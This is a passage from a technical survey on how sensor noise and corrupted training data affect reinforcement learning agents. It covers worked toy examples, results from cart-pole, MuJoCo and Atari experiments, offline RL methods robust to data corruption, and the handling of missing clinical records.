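The survey instead covers methods that use what an agent learned on one task to speed up its learning on another, so the agent normally keeps learning after the switch. Of the five measures of success that Taylor and Stone discuss, the closest is "jumpstart", which compares the agent's initial performance on the new task with an untrained agent's. By that measure, a noise-trained policy that earned only half the return available on clean observations could still count as a success. They also mention negative transfer, in which earlier training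 makes the learner worse, but they describe it as a risk of choosing an unsuitable first task, not as an effect of noise. The claim therefore needs evidence from experiments that vary the noise separately in training and testing.

### Perfect learning for the wrong sensor

An agent trained on noisy observations can do badly on clean ones because it never learned a good policy, or because the policy it learned is right for a noisy sensor but not for a clean one. The two-door example shows how large the second kind of loss can be. As before, the right door earns 1, the wrong door loses 3, and declining earns 0.

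Suppose the software replaces 60% of the readings with a door picked at random. Half of the replacements are correct by luck, so the sensor names the correct door with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Opening the named door earns 4 × 0.7 − 3 = −0.2 on average, so an agent with one reading does best to decline every time. If the software then stops replacing readings, the agent could earn 1 each time by opening the named door, but its policy is still to decline, so it earns 0.

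With two readings, the best policy is to open a door when both readings indicate it and to decline otherwise. The readings agree on the correct door with probability 0.49 and on the wrong one with probability 0.09, so this policy earns 0.49 − 3 × 0.09 = 0.22. With a clean sensor, both readings are always correct, so the same policy earns 1, the maximum possible.

Missing observations and random replacements have different effects. For each kind of corruption, the table shows the reward the best policy earns with that corruption and the reward the same policy earns with a clean sensor.

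| What happens to 60% of readings in training | One reading, corrupted | One reading, clean | Two readings, corrupted | Two readings, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing and flagged | 0.4 | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Missing, shown as "left" | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Replaced by a random door | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 1 |

When gaps are flagged, any reading that arrives is correct, so the best response to it is the same with or without gaps. When the software instead fills gaps with "left", two "left" readings raise the agent's belief that the prize is on the left to only 0.735, just below the 0.75 at which opening the door breaks even. The agent learns to open a door only after it has seen "right" at least once, so with a clean sensor it misses every prize on the left, however much it has practised.

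A policy's return in training doesn't show how well it will transfer, because two policies can earn almost the same return in training and very different returns with a clean sensor. If the software replaces 49% of single readings at random, opening the named door earns 0.02 on average in training, so the best policy opens it and earns 1 with a clean sensor. At 51%, the best policy declines to open the door and earns 0 both in training and with a clean sensor.

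### A one-step control problem

When actions vary continuously, the loss is usually more gradual. In the following problem, the state s has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The agent chooses a number u and pays a cost of (s + u)², so it should choose u = −s if it can see s. Its sensor adds independent noise with a variance of 0.25. If the agent sets u to −k times the reading, its average cost is

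(1 − k)² + 0.25k²

where k is the gain. The first term is the part of s that the agent leaves uncorrected, and the second is the cost of reacting to noise. The total is lowest at k = 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. With a clean sensor only the first term remains, so the best gain is 1. The table also includes an agent that stopped learning too early.

| Agent | Gain | Cost with noise | Cost with clean readings |
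|---|---|---|---|
| Trained well with noise | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Trained well on clean readings | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Trained badly with noise | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The first two agents each win in the conditions they trained for. The third loses to both of them in both conditions.

For noise of variance v, the best gain is 1 ÷ (1 + v), the loss with noise is v ÷ (1 + v), and the loss with clean readings is the square of that. Mild noise in training therefore does very little harm. If the noise has a fifth of the state's standard deviation, v is 0.04, and the well-trained agent's loss with clean readings is only 0.0015. An agent that could correct its error repeatedly would lose even less from being too cautious. With a gain of 0.8 and clean readings, each correction leaves a fifth of the remaining error, so two corrections leave 4% of the original error.

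All three agents do better once the noise stops, although the noise-trained ones do worse than the agent trained on clean readings. A claim that a policy "fails" in clean conditions could mean that it does worse than it did under noise, or that it does worse than an agent trained on clean readings. Some policies do get worse when a fault disappears. For example, an agent that has learned to allow for a constant sensor offset of 5 cm will park its cart 5 cm off centre after someone repairs the sensor.

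### Agents that failed to learn

Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole results fit Liu and Ma's claim best. They trained PPO and RAP for a million steps at each of several levels of white noise, then tested every policy at several levels. With any noise in the training observations, the average return dropped to nearly zero.

Policies trained with little or no noise almost always did better than those trained with more, even in the noisier tests. The agents that trained with more noise had failed to find a better policy that was available to them. Lost information can't explain the gap, because both groups had to act on the same noisy readings in those tests. A policy that suits noisy readings but not clean ones can't explain it either, because such a policy should have done well in the noisier tests.

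Glossop and colleagues suggest that the agents could not learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and of the noise at the same time. Their reward of exp(−J), where J is the cost of a step, may have made this harder, because it is close to zero whenever the agent does badly. A step with J = 5 gives a reward of 0.007, and one with J = 6 gives 0.002. If noise makes all the early attempts go badly, the agent has little information about which were better.

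More training may not have helped. When Glossop and colleagues trained PPO for up to two million steps with random forces on the pole, the policies got worse. They did not test longer training with observation noise.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar failure on one of five simulated tasks. They trained PPO with observation noise of 0.2 and compared it with ordinary PPO under several kinds of disturbance, summing the returns over a range of disturbance sizes. One set of tests used noisy sensors, while another used clean sensors but changed the physical properties of the robot or its surroundings from one episode to the next. The table gives the average scores of 12 policies.

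| Task | Noisy sensors: clean-trained | Noisy sensors: noise-trained | Clean sensors, altered physics: clean-trained | Clean sensors, altered physics: noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 966 | 1,456 | 2,114 | 2,314 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,030 | 1,787 | 1,871 | 3,589 |
| Hopper | 593 | 582 | 1,640 | 1,168 |
| Single pendulum | 130 | 54 | 942 | 775 |
| Double pendulum | 923 | 161 | 7,014 | 1,179 |

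In none of the tasks did noise-trained policies score higher than clean-trained ones under noise but lower with clean sensors, as they would if they suited only noisy sensors. They did better in both tests on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and worse in both on the two pendulums. On the double pendulum, they scored only 17% as much as clean-trained policies in each test, so their training must have failed. Hopper comes closest to the pattern, with almost equal scores under noise and a lower score with clean sensors, but the noise-trained scores there had a standard deviation of 814.

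The single pendulum results suggest that some runs failed while others succeeded. The noise-trained policies averaged 775 out of a possible 1,000 or so with clean sensors, with a standard deviation of 382. Nine perfect runs and three that scored about 100 would give nearly the same figures. In that case, no individual policy would have scored close to the average.

### Policies that kept their clean return

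On Walker2d, Zhao and colleagues also report exact returns for each level of sensor noise, including none:

| Noise in testing | Clean-trained | Trained with noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,724 | 3,683 |
| 0.2 | 2,522 | 3,036 |
| 0.4 | 938 | 1,304 |

When tested on clean readings, the noise-trained policies earned 1% less reward, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. They earned 20% more at the noise level they had trained with and 39% more at twice that level. These results contradict Liu and Ma's claim, taken as a general rule.

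Returns during training understated how much the policies learned with noise. They averaged 1,424 with noise and 3,129 without, but the finished noise-trained policies averaged 3,036 when tested with the same noise. Random exploratory actions may account for some of the gap between training and test returns, since they could be especially harmful to a robot whose readings are already unreliable.

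Training noise made even less difference in *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning*. Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020) simulated a cylinder in a steady stream of air. The agent read 12 pressure sensors in the cylinder's wake and blew or sucked air through two small jets to reduce drag. They trained batches of 20 policies with different levels of sensor noise and tested them at noise levels from 0 to 1, where 1 means the noise has a standard deviation equal to the average pressure. The level of training noise had no significant effect on performance, and the policies trained without noise were slightly more robust overall.

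The agents trained with noise may have had little to gain by adapting to it. A clean-trained policy reduced drag by 18.4% with clean readings and by 17.8% at a noise level of 0.1, even though that noise was more than five times as large as the variation in the pressure signal. Paris and colleagues attribute this to feedback, which lets the agent correct a mistake at the next step, and perhaps to the independence of the errors. They give the highest training noise as 0.1 in one place but discuss levels up to 0.5 in another. If 0.1 is right, noise-trained policies could have gained less than one percentage point by adapting, so the lack of a difference is unsurprising.

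In a third study, Rodić (2025) returned to pole balancing and got nearly the opposite result from Glossop and colleagues. *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared four versions of PPO, with and without training noise and with and without a recurrent network. The tasks were simulated motorway driving and CartPole-v1, in which the agent earns one point for every step it keeps the pole up, to a maximum of 500. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds.

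The memoryless agents that trained with noise kept a high return on clean readings, and their return fell less than ordinary PPO's as the test noise increased. In the driving task, they scored more than 18 at a noise level of 0.5, while ordinary PPO fell from about 30 to 10.

Rodić chose the amount of training noise by testing agents on clean CartPole readings and picking the level with the highest return. That level was 0.1, and agents trained with more noise, or with none, scored lower. This preliminary comparison favoured a little training noise, but it used only three agents per level. Agents trained at a level chosen for its high return on clean readings will also tend to lose little return on clean readings in later tests. The thesis gives two values, 0.1 and 0.2, for the noise in the final training runs.

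The 500-point limit could also hide a small loss in performance. An agent that keeps the pole upright but lets the cart wander scores 500, the same as one that holds the cart still. The two agents would score differently under the reward in Glossop and colleagues' cart-pole task.

### Memory and missing frames

Rodić's recurrent agents show why a low score on clean observations needs a control. On CartPole with clean readings, recurrent PPO scored 229 points less than ordinary PPO, although neither had trained with noise. The recurrent agent that did train with noise also had a lower return than the memoryless agents at low noise levels. Without the clean-trained recurrent agent for comparison, readers could blame the training noise for a problem the recurrent network already had.

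The thesis summarises robustness by averaging an agent's return over all noise levels and dividing by its clean return. An agent can therefore score well because its clean return is low. Recurrent PPO came first on CartPole by this measure, with a return of roughly 270 on clean readings and 290 at the highest noise level, but ordinary PPO had a higher return at every noise level up to 0.3.

Memory has a clearer role when readings are missing. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) uses a flickering version of the video game Pong in which each frame is blank with probability 0.5. A single frame shows the ball's position but not its direction, so the agent has to combine several frames. The paper compares a deep Q-network that receives the last ten frames with a recurrent version that receives one frame at a time and trains on sequences of ten.

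After training on flickering Pong, the recurrent agent did better as the tests hid fewer frames. It could therefore use the additional information without further training, and had not become dependent on the corruption. But it may not have matched an agent trained on ordinary Pong. A policy can improve when the corruption stops and still fall short of the best clean policy, as the agent with a gain of 0.8 did in the control problem.

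Blank frames resemble flagged gaps, because the agent can easily recognise them and every visible frame is correct. Any four consecutive frames are all visible with probability 1/16, so the agent often practises on short clean sequences during training. An agent trained with sensor noise on every reading never gets this practice.

The length of the memory matters too. At least two of the last four frames are visible 69% of the time, and at least two of the last ten are visible 99% of the time. An agent that remembers ten frames can therefore nearly always estimate the ball's speed during training, and the estimate remains useful when every frame is visible.

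Hausknecht and Stone also tested the reverse on nine Atari games, taking the best policies from ordinary training and making the games flicker only during testing. Both kinds of network lost much of their score, but the recurrent one kept a larger share at every level of flickering. On the ordinary games, the two did about equally well on average, though each did much better than the other in some games. The recurrent network scored 2,875 to the other's 519 in Frostbite, but 3,269 to the other's 6,923 in Beam Rider.

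Memory could also worsen performance on clean observations. Suppose an agent learns to average the last five readings of a cart's position to reduce noise. If the cart moves 2 cm per step, the average is 4 cm behind its true position. This delay may be worthwhile with a noisy sensor, but it has no benefit with a clean one. A more flexible agent could detect that successive readings have become consistent and start relying on the latest, if the noise level varied enough in training for it to learn this.

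### Why the grids disagree

The table compares the four experiments that added noise to continuous readings. The tasks are very different, so the step counts are only a rough guide to how thoroughly each agent learned.

| Study | Task | Training steps | Training noise | Clean return after noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossop and colleagues | Cart-pole | 1 million | Several levels | Near zero |
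| Zhao and colleagues | Walker2d | 4 million | 0.2 | 1% lower |
| Paris and colleagues | Air flow | 96,000 | Up to 0.1 or 0.5 of average pressure | Little changed |
| Rodić | CartPole-v1 | 100,000 | 0.1 or 0.2 | Remained high |

A short training budget could make noisy training look worse than it is. In the traffic experiments, Liu and Ma found that the number of episodes an agent needed to reach a given score grew exponentially with the share of missing data, when it could reach that score at all. A budget that is long enough for clean readings may therefore be too short for corrupted ones. But budget alone doesn't explain the results in the table, because Rodić's cart-pole agents succeeded with a tenth as many training steps as Glossop and colleagues used.

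The noise scale probably matters more. CartPole-v1 ends an episode once the pole leans by about 12 degrees, so noise of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) can easily make a safe pole look about to fall. Rodić also selected a noise level at which agents learned well, whereas Glossop and colleagues tested noise levels up to the point of failure.

Some tasks may leave less room for mistakes during training. An inexperienced agent that misjudges a double pendulum loses control almost at once, so it collects short episodes that contain little of the behaviour it needs to learn. The flow around a cylinder doesn't collapse after one bad action, so the agent always gets a full episode of data. This explanation fits the pendulum failures in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but not Rodić's success at balancing a pole. The two cart-pole tasks differ in their rewards, actions and noise levels, and nobody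 has varied these one at a time, so the reason for their opposite results is unknown.

The remaining factor is memory. None of the agents in the table used the recurrent networks that helped with flickering games, although Rodić tested some separately. In the two-door example, a second reading raised the clean return from 0 to 1. An agent that can combine readings doesn't have to ignore a noisy sensor, so it may learn a policy that also works on a clean one. But such a policy is harder to learn, as Rodić's recurrent agents show.

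### Noise in the environment

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent trained in a noisy game with one trained in the same game without noise, then tests both in the noisy game. In many of 60 variations of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, the agent trained without noise scored higher. This result is related to work on noisy sensors but is not evidence about them.

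Bono and colleagues added noise to the transition probabilities. For example, a ghost in Pac-Man could occasionally move to a place that the ordinary rules don't allow. The agents still saw the true position of everything on the screen. They were trained without noise and tested with it, so the results can't show how a noise-trained agent performs in clean conditions.

These experiments support the view that noise can disrupt learning without hiding the state. Most of the agents stored their Q-values in a table, so they could represent a good policy for the noisy game, but those trained in that game often failed to find one as good as the policy clean training produced. The same problem may contribute to the failures of noise-trained cart-pole agents, in addition to any difficulty caused by hidden information.

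Bono and colleagues link the effect to exploration. Training in the noisy game gave better results mainly when it led the agent to explore states and actions that the agent trained in the clean game had missed. When both agents had explored nearly the same states and actions, clean training was as good or better. The correlation between the difference in exploration and the difference in reward was moderate in Pac-Man (magnitude 0.43) and weaker in Pong (0.26), so exploration explains only part of the effect.

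An agent trained on clean observations can come to rely on its own routine instead of remembering what it saw, which may explain why noise sometimes helps. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, describe an agent that sees a green or purple signal at the start of a maze and must reach the goal of the same colour. During training, it learns to take one route after a green signal and another after a purple one. Its location then reveals which signal it saw, so it no longer has to remember the colour. When Suau and colleagues added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one route to the other, it went to the wrong goal.

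The policy suited its training conditions but not the new ones, even though the agent's observations were as accurate as before. If the ice had been there during training, location would have been an unreliable clue, so the agent would have had a reason to remember the signal. A policy that remembers the signal would also work without ice. Sensor noise could similarly help a robot by making it visit situations it would otherwise avoid. This may partly explain why noise-trained HalfCheetah policies scored almost twice as high as clean-trained ones when the sensors were clean but the physics had changed.

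### How to tell the causes apart

It is still most useful to compare noise-trained and clean-trained policies under the noise used in training, where a policy that has adapted to its sensor should perform better.

A noise-trained policy can outperform a clean-trained one under noise and still be poorly trained, because the clean-trained policy may itself perform badly there. In the control problem, a noise-trained agent with a gain of 0.7 has a loss of 0.21 under noise, compared with 0.25 for the clean-trained agent. With clean readings, its loss is 0.09, while the best noise-trained policy has a loss of 0.04, so more than half of its clean loss comes from imperfect learning. To detect this, an experimenter needs a better reference for the noisy task, such as agents trained with multi-step targets or periodic resets, both of which recovered large performance losses in the experiments described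 earlier.

An experimenter can also compare the actions both policies take in the same clean states. A policy that has adapted to noise should usually react in the same direction as the clean-trained one, but less strongly. If its actions bear no relation to the state, it has probably not learned the task. Comparing individual runs also helps, because successful adaptation should produce a similar drop in performance in each run, while unstable learning tends to make only some runs fail.

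Brief retraining on clean observations tests how much of the loss is easy to repair. The two-door agent that learned to decline assigns a value of −0.2 to opening the named door and 0 to declining. With a learning rate of 0.1, two successful openings on clean readings raise the first estimate to −0.08 and then to 0.028, after which the agent prefers to open the door. It must explore to make those two attempts, because its current policy always declines. If faulty learning had left the estimate at −50, the agent would need 38 successful openings.

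For a neural network, the retraining needs at least two controls. The first is a new network trained only on clean readings for the same number of steps. If the noise-trained network reaches a good score much sooner than the new one, it had already learned something useful. If it takes longer, the noisy training gave it a worse starting point than random weights, perhaps because its Q-values diverged or it lost plasticity. The second control is a clean-trained network that receives the same additional training, because it may still be improving too. Both the speed of recovery and the final score matter, and both are among the measures Taylor and Stone recommend for transfer between tasks.

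If the algorithm uses a replay buffer, the experimenter should empty it before the clean phase. Otherwise, the agent will keep training on the noisy observations left in it. The experimenter should also give every network the same amount of new data before its first update in that phase.

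## Offline experiments that learn from corrupted recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from recorded experience without acting in the environment. This is useful where an untrained agent's mistakes would be dangerous, as in medicine. Each recorded transition (s, a, r, s′) consists of an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. Because the agent can't test its estimates while it learns, it can't discover that it has overestimated an action that the recordings rarely contain. Most offline algorithms therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions or lower the Q-values of unfamiliar ones.

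Researchers usually take clean recordings, corrupt part of them, train an agent on the result and test it in a clean simulator. Like the online experiments that vary training and test noise, these experiments provide evidence of how training on corrupted data affects performance in clean conditions. Noise can't make the agent collect worse data, as it can in online training, because the recorded actions came from an agent that saw clean observations. The corruption affects only what the new agent learns from the recordings.

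### An impossibility theorem

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves that when the data covers some actions poorly, no algorithm can both learn well from all clean datasets and withstand a small amount of corruption. The proof uses a choice between two actions. This is a different team from the one that tested worst-case sensor errors.

Suppose a dataset records 10,000 choices, each with a reward of 0 or 1. Action *a* appears 100 times and always earns 1. Action *b* appears 9,900 times and earns 0.5 on average. Two explanations fit this dataset equally well:

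- Nobody altered the data, and *a* really does earn 1 every time.
- Action *a* always earns 0, and an adversary changed all 100 of its rewards to 1.

An algorithm that learns well from clean data must choose *a*, which loses 0.5 per choice if the adversary altered the data. Choosing *b* would lose 0.5 if the data was clean. The adversary needs to alter only 1% of the records.

More generally, if *a* makes up a share p of the data and the adversary can alter a share ε, the loss in this construction is ε/(2p). With ε at 1%, the loss is 0.5 when p is 1%, but only 0.01 when p is 50%. The theorem applies to any algorithm whose shortfall on clean data shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. For each such algorithm and every ε up to one half, there is a problem in which an adversary can make the algorithm lose at least 0.5 with probability at least one quarter. A larger dataset doesn't help, because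 the adversary can alter proportionally more records.

The best action in the corrupted case is *b*, which makes up 99% of the data. Good coverage of the best action is therefore not enough, because false records can make a rare alternative look better. An algorithm given ε can allow for this by treating its estimates for rarely recorded actions as less reliable, and Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for one such algorithm. An online agent could instead collect a few more samples of *a*.

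Some loss is unavoidable even with good coverage. With 64 states and four actions, there are 256 state-action pairs, so at least one makes up no more than 0.4% of the data. An adversary who can alter 1% of the records could rewrite every record of that pair.

The theorem lets the adversary replace any part of a transition, including either observation, but the proof changes only rewards, so it doesn't show that corrupted observations alone can cause the failure. A similar argument should work for next observations, though. If *a* led to a state with value 0 and the adversary changed the recorded next state to one with value 1, the same ambiguity would arise.

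The result also concerns deliberate corruption, whereas random errors in 1% of the records would affect only about one of the 100 records of *a*. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) still uses this model of an attacker who can alter a fixed share of the data.

### Corrupted observations in robot recordings

Experiments usually corrupt a much larger share of the data, but at random. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used recordings from the training of SAC agents on HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. In separate experiments, they corrupted one of the four parts in 30% of the transitions. To corrupt an observation, they added a random error of up to one standard deviation to each of its readings. They tested the policies in the clean simulator with four random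 seeds, using a scale on which 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert.

The algorithms use the recordings in different ways:

- Behaviour cloning trains a network to reproduce the recorded action from the observation, and ignores rewards and next observations.
- EDAC trains several Q-networks and acts on a cautious combination of their estimates.
- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the Q-values of actions outside the recordings.
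- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns values from the recorded actions, then imitates those actions, giving more weight to the ones with higher estimated values.
- Robust IQL (RIQL) is a version of IQL that Yang and colleagues modified to tolerate corruption.
- Decision Transformer predicts the recorded action from a sequence of recent observations, actions and returns-to-go. A return-to-go is the total reward that the recording contains from that step onward.

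The table shows average scores over the three robots.

| Algorithm | Current observation corrupted | Next observation corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| CQL | 23.7 | 9.9 |
| IQL | 33.5 | 18.6 |
| RIQL | 39.4 | 57.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 51.1 | 51.1 |

Decision Transformer has the same score in both columns because it stores each observation only once, so the two kinds of corruption are identical for it.

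Yang and colleagues report each algorithm's average percentage loss over all four kinds of corruption, but not its clean score. If these percentages apply to the average scores, the clean averages were about 63 for IQL and 72 for RIQL. Corrupting the current observation therefore reduced both algorithms' scores by almost half. Behaviour cloning lost only about a tenth of its score, but its clean score was just 23.8.

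Corrupted actions and rewards usually did less harm. IQL scored 63.3 with corrupted actions and 59.1 with corrupted rewards, while RIQL scored 72.7 and 70.5. EDAC scored 77.1 with corrupted actions but only 15.2 with corrupted rewards. The four kinds of corruption can't be ranked in general from these comparisons, because the errors had different scales. The false rewards, for instance, were random numbers between −30 and 30.

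The quality of the recordings also mattered. In a second set, half the data came from experts. When current observations were corrupted, behaviour cloning averaged 70.2 on this set, about the same as its clean score, while IQL averaged 55.1 and RIQL 85.7. IQL did better when the next observation was corrupted, scoring 83.5. This reverses the order in the table, so neither kind of observation error is always worse.

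A policy that had only adapted to this noise should have lost much less. Errors spread evenly over one standard deviation in each direction have a third of the reading's variance, so if they affect 30% of the readings, they add a tenth of the variance on average. In the one-step control problem from the previous section, the best gain for this amount of noise is 0.91, which gives a cost of only 0.008 with clean readings. The much larger losses of IQL and RIQL suggest that learning went wrong. However, a robot's balance may depend on small differences between readings, and noise of this size could hide them almost completely.

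Surprisingly, errors chosen by an adversary were no worse than random ones when they affected only the current observation. RIQL averaged 39.4 with random errors and 52.2 with adversarial ones, CQL averaged 23.7 and 48.3, and IQL's average barely changed. The adversary chose the errors that most reduced a previously trained agent's Q-value for the recorded action, which doesn't necessarily minimise the return of a policy that later learns from the data. The attacks on finished policies described earlier, which exploited each policy's own responses to its observations, did far more damage.

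### How a corrupted next observation enters the TD target

Suppose an agent is learning the value of an action that earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 50. With γ = 0.99, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5. A corrupted next observation changes the estimate as follows:

1. The algorithm looks up the value of the false reading instead of the true one. The false reading may describe an impossible posture, for which the network has no reliable estimate. If the network returns −200, the target becomes 1 + 0.99 × (−200) = −197.
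2. Ordinary TD learning minimises squared error, so the estimate moves towards the average target. If one record in ten has this error, the average is 0.9 × 50.5 + 0.1 × (−197) = 25.75, about half the correct value.
3. The estimate of 25.75 then enters the targets of earlier steps, which spreads the error to transitions whose own readings are correct.
4. The policy learns to avoid the action, or to imitate it less often, because its value looks too low.

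Yang and colleagues found that corrupted next observations gave the targets a heavy-tailed distribution, one with many extreme values. Corrupted rewards had little effect on its shape. Returns were generally lower when the tails were heavier.

RIQL addresses this with the Huber loss, which treats small errors like squared error but limits the influence of large ones. For an error x and a threshold δ, it is

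x² ÷ 2δ if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

With δ = 1, the one false target in the example can pull the estimate no harder than a target that is off by 1. The nine correct targets balance this pull at an estimate of 50.4, which is close to the correct value.

RIQL also changes how IQL combines its Q-value estimates, because IQL's method makes heavy tails worse. IQL trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate, which normally limits overestimation. But when some targets are extremely low, repeatedly choosing the lower estimate can drive the values towards large negative numbers. RIQL instead uses a less extreme quantile of several estimates. On Hopper with corrupted next observations, IQL scored 1.3 and RIQL scored 51.5.

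When the current observation is corrupted, a correct target is paired with the wrong situation. Imitation then also trains the policy to take the recorded action in a situation where nobody took it. The Huber loss limits the effect of extreme targets, so it doesn't correct this mismatch, which may explain why RIQL gained much less over IQL under this kind of corruption.

### Why imitation and sequence models may suffer less

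Behaviour cloning avoids false targets because it has no TD targets. IQL avoids part of the problem by imitating recorded actions instead of searching for the action with the highest Q-value. Yang and colleagues tested the role of imitation by keeping IQL's value learning but training the policy to maximise the learned Q-values. With 10% of each part corrupted, performance fell to nearly zero, well below behaviour cloning, so imitation was important to IQL's robustness.

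They also prove an upper bound on IQL's loss. The part of the bound caused by corruption is

(2 R_max ÷ (1 − γ)²) × √(Mζ ÷ N)

where R_max is the largest reward, N the number of transitions, ζ the total amount of corruption, and M a measure of how poorly the data covers the relevant policies. More data reduces this term only if corruption grows more slowly than the dataset. At a constant 30%, it doesn't shrink. With γ = 0.99, the factor before the square root is 20,000 × R_max, so this bound, like the earlier one for worst-case sensor errors, is too loose to predict actual losses.

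Decision Transformer may handle corrupted observations better for two reasons. First, it is trained to predict the recorded actions, which remain correct when only observations are corrupted, and it computes return-to-go by summing recorded rewards instead of bootstrapping. Second, it can use earlier observations when the latest one is wrong.

How researchers store the data affects this comparison. Yang and colleagues corrupted s and s′ independently, as if each transition were a separate record. In a continuous recording, the same reading is the next observation of one transition and the current observation of the following one. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* uses this arrangement. With 30% of readings corrupted, 1 − 0.7² = 51% of transitions contain at least one false observation.

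On the full set of corrupted robot recordings, Decision Transformer averaged 42.1, RIQL 22.7 and Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) 46.9. RDT randomly removes parts of the network's internal signals during training and gives less weight to actions and rewards that it predicts badly. With only a tenth of the recordings, the averages fell to 20.1 for Decision Transformer, 9.7 for RIQL and 23.1 for RDT. These lower scores reflect the shortage of data as well as the corruption.

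The additional false observations don't explain all of RIQL's drop from 39.4 in the earlier study to 22.7 in the later one. There, RIQL trained for one million steps instead of three million, and may not have converged. Decision Transformer also scored nine points lower in the later study, although its data was corrupted in the same way in both. Its average score with corrupted actions differed even more, at 20.7 in Yang and colleagues' experiments and 52.4 in the later ones. Small differences between scores from separate papers are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

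History doesn't explain all of Decision Transformer's robustness either. In tests that varied its inputs, longer histories helped on simulated kitchen tasks, but performance on the robot tasks depended more on the return-to-go. In four maze tasks with rare rewards, Decision Transformer scored zero whichever part of the data Yang and colleagues corrupted. Without results from clean data for those mazes, we can't tell whether corruption caused the failure.

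### Removing or repairing false observations

In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether deleting exactly the samples they had corrupted in the robot recordings would restore clean performance. Current algorithms did not fully recover, particularly with only a tenth of the data, and sequence models failed on the incomplete recordings. Deletion replaces false observations with known gaps, so the remaining shortfall comes from missing data and from methods that can't handle it.

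ADG repairs the false samples instead. It first trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the partly corrupted recordings. It flags samples as corrupted if this model predicts a lot of noise in them. A second diffusion model then trains on the remaining samples and replaces the flagged ones. Both models use the steps before and after each sample, which is possible only because the recording is already finished. In the robot tasks, policies trained on the repaired data performed close to the level reached with clean data.

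Repair can also introduce errors. In the RDT experiments, using the network to correct observations lowered performance, so the final method corrects only actions and rewards. Observations are harder to predict partly because they contain more values. In the kitchen tasks, for example, each observation has 60 readings, while each action has only nine values.

*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) changes the training procedure instead of the data. Before each update to the value network, the method temporarily shifts the weights in the direction that most increases the error. It then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights. This favours solutions that remain accurate when the weights change slightly.

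With 30% of observations randomly corrupted, the method raised IQL's average score across three robots and three seeds from 34.7 to 46.1, and RIQL's from 33.5 to 39.3. Unmodified RIQL did no better than unmodified IQL, so its small advantage in the original study may not be reliable. Xu and Chen also chose the size of the weight shift separately for each robot, so the gains may be smaller on a new task.

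Other recent papers add little evidence about corrupted observations. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) considers agents that train on recordings and then continue learning online, with corruption possible in both stages. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) tests corruption by replacing 20% to 40% of the actions with random ones, but leaves the observations intact.

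### Missing entries in clinical records

Clinical records are harder to work with because there may be no clean version to test against. Shortreed and colleagues (2011) used multiple imputation to apply reinforcement learning to data from a clinical trial. Chasalow and colleagues, who developed an online version, explain that imputation is easier offline because analysts can model the whole record and check the result before they learn a policy from it.

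The standard procedure fits a statistical model to the recorded values, draws several plausible versions of the missing ones and analyses each completed dataset. Suppose five completed datasets give estimated benefits of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for one treatment over another, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The combined estimate is 3. Its variance is the average variance within the datasets plus 1 + 1/5 times the variance between them:

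1 + 1.2 × 2.5 = 4

The standard error is therefore 2. An analyst who used only the third dataset would report the same benefit far too confidently, with a standard error of 1.

Filling in missing values from the whole record can also give the agent information that a doctor wouldn't have had. If Monday's temperature is missing, Tuesday's may help to estimate it, but no policy can use Tuesday's reading to choose Monday's treatment. If Tuesday's temperature is normal because the treatment worked, an imputation model that ignores the treatment could estimate a normal temperature for Monday too, which would hide the treatment's benefit.

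### When nobody knows the true state

Some policies can be evaluated without knowing the true state. Suppose a trial assigns treatments with known probabilities that depend only on the recorded history h. Analysts can then estimate the return of another policy π by weighting each patient's outcome by

π(a₁ | h₁) ÷ μ(a₁ | h₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) ÷ μ(a₂ | h₂) × …

where μ gives the trial's assignment probabilities. The hidden state affects how patients respond and which readings go missing, but these processes are the same under both policies, so their probabilities cancel. The calculation requires accurate outcomes and a trial that sometimes used every treatment the new policy would choose. It does not require imputation, because "missing" can be part of the recorded history.

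If a trial chose between two treatments by coin toss, researchers can evaluate a new policy by averaging the outcomes of patients whose treatment happened to match it. Half the patients match after one decision, but only about one in 1,000 after ten. The estimate also applies only while sensors keep failing in the same way, so it can't show how the policy would perform with clean readings.

Ordinary hospital records are harder to interpret because doctors may respond to something that nobody writes down. Suppose half the patients are severely ill, but the record doesn't show which ones. A drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 40% for severe cases and from 80% to 90% for mild ones. Doctors give it to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. In the record, 50% of treated patients recover, compared with 70% of untreated patients, so a helpful drug appears harmful. More records of the same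 kind would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct it.

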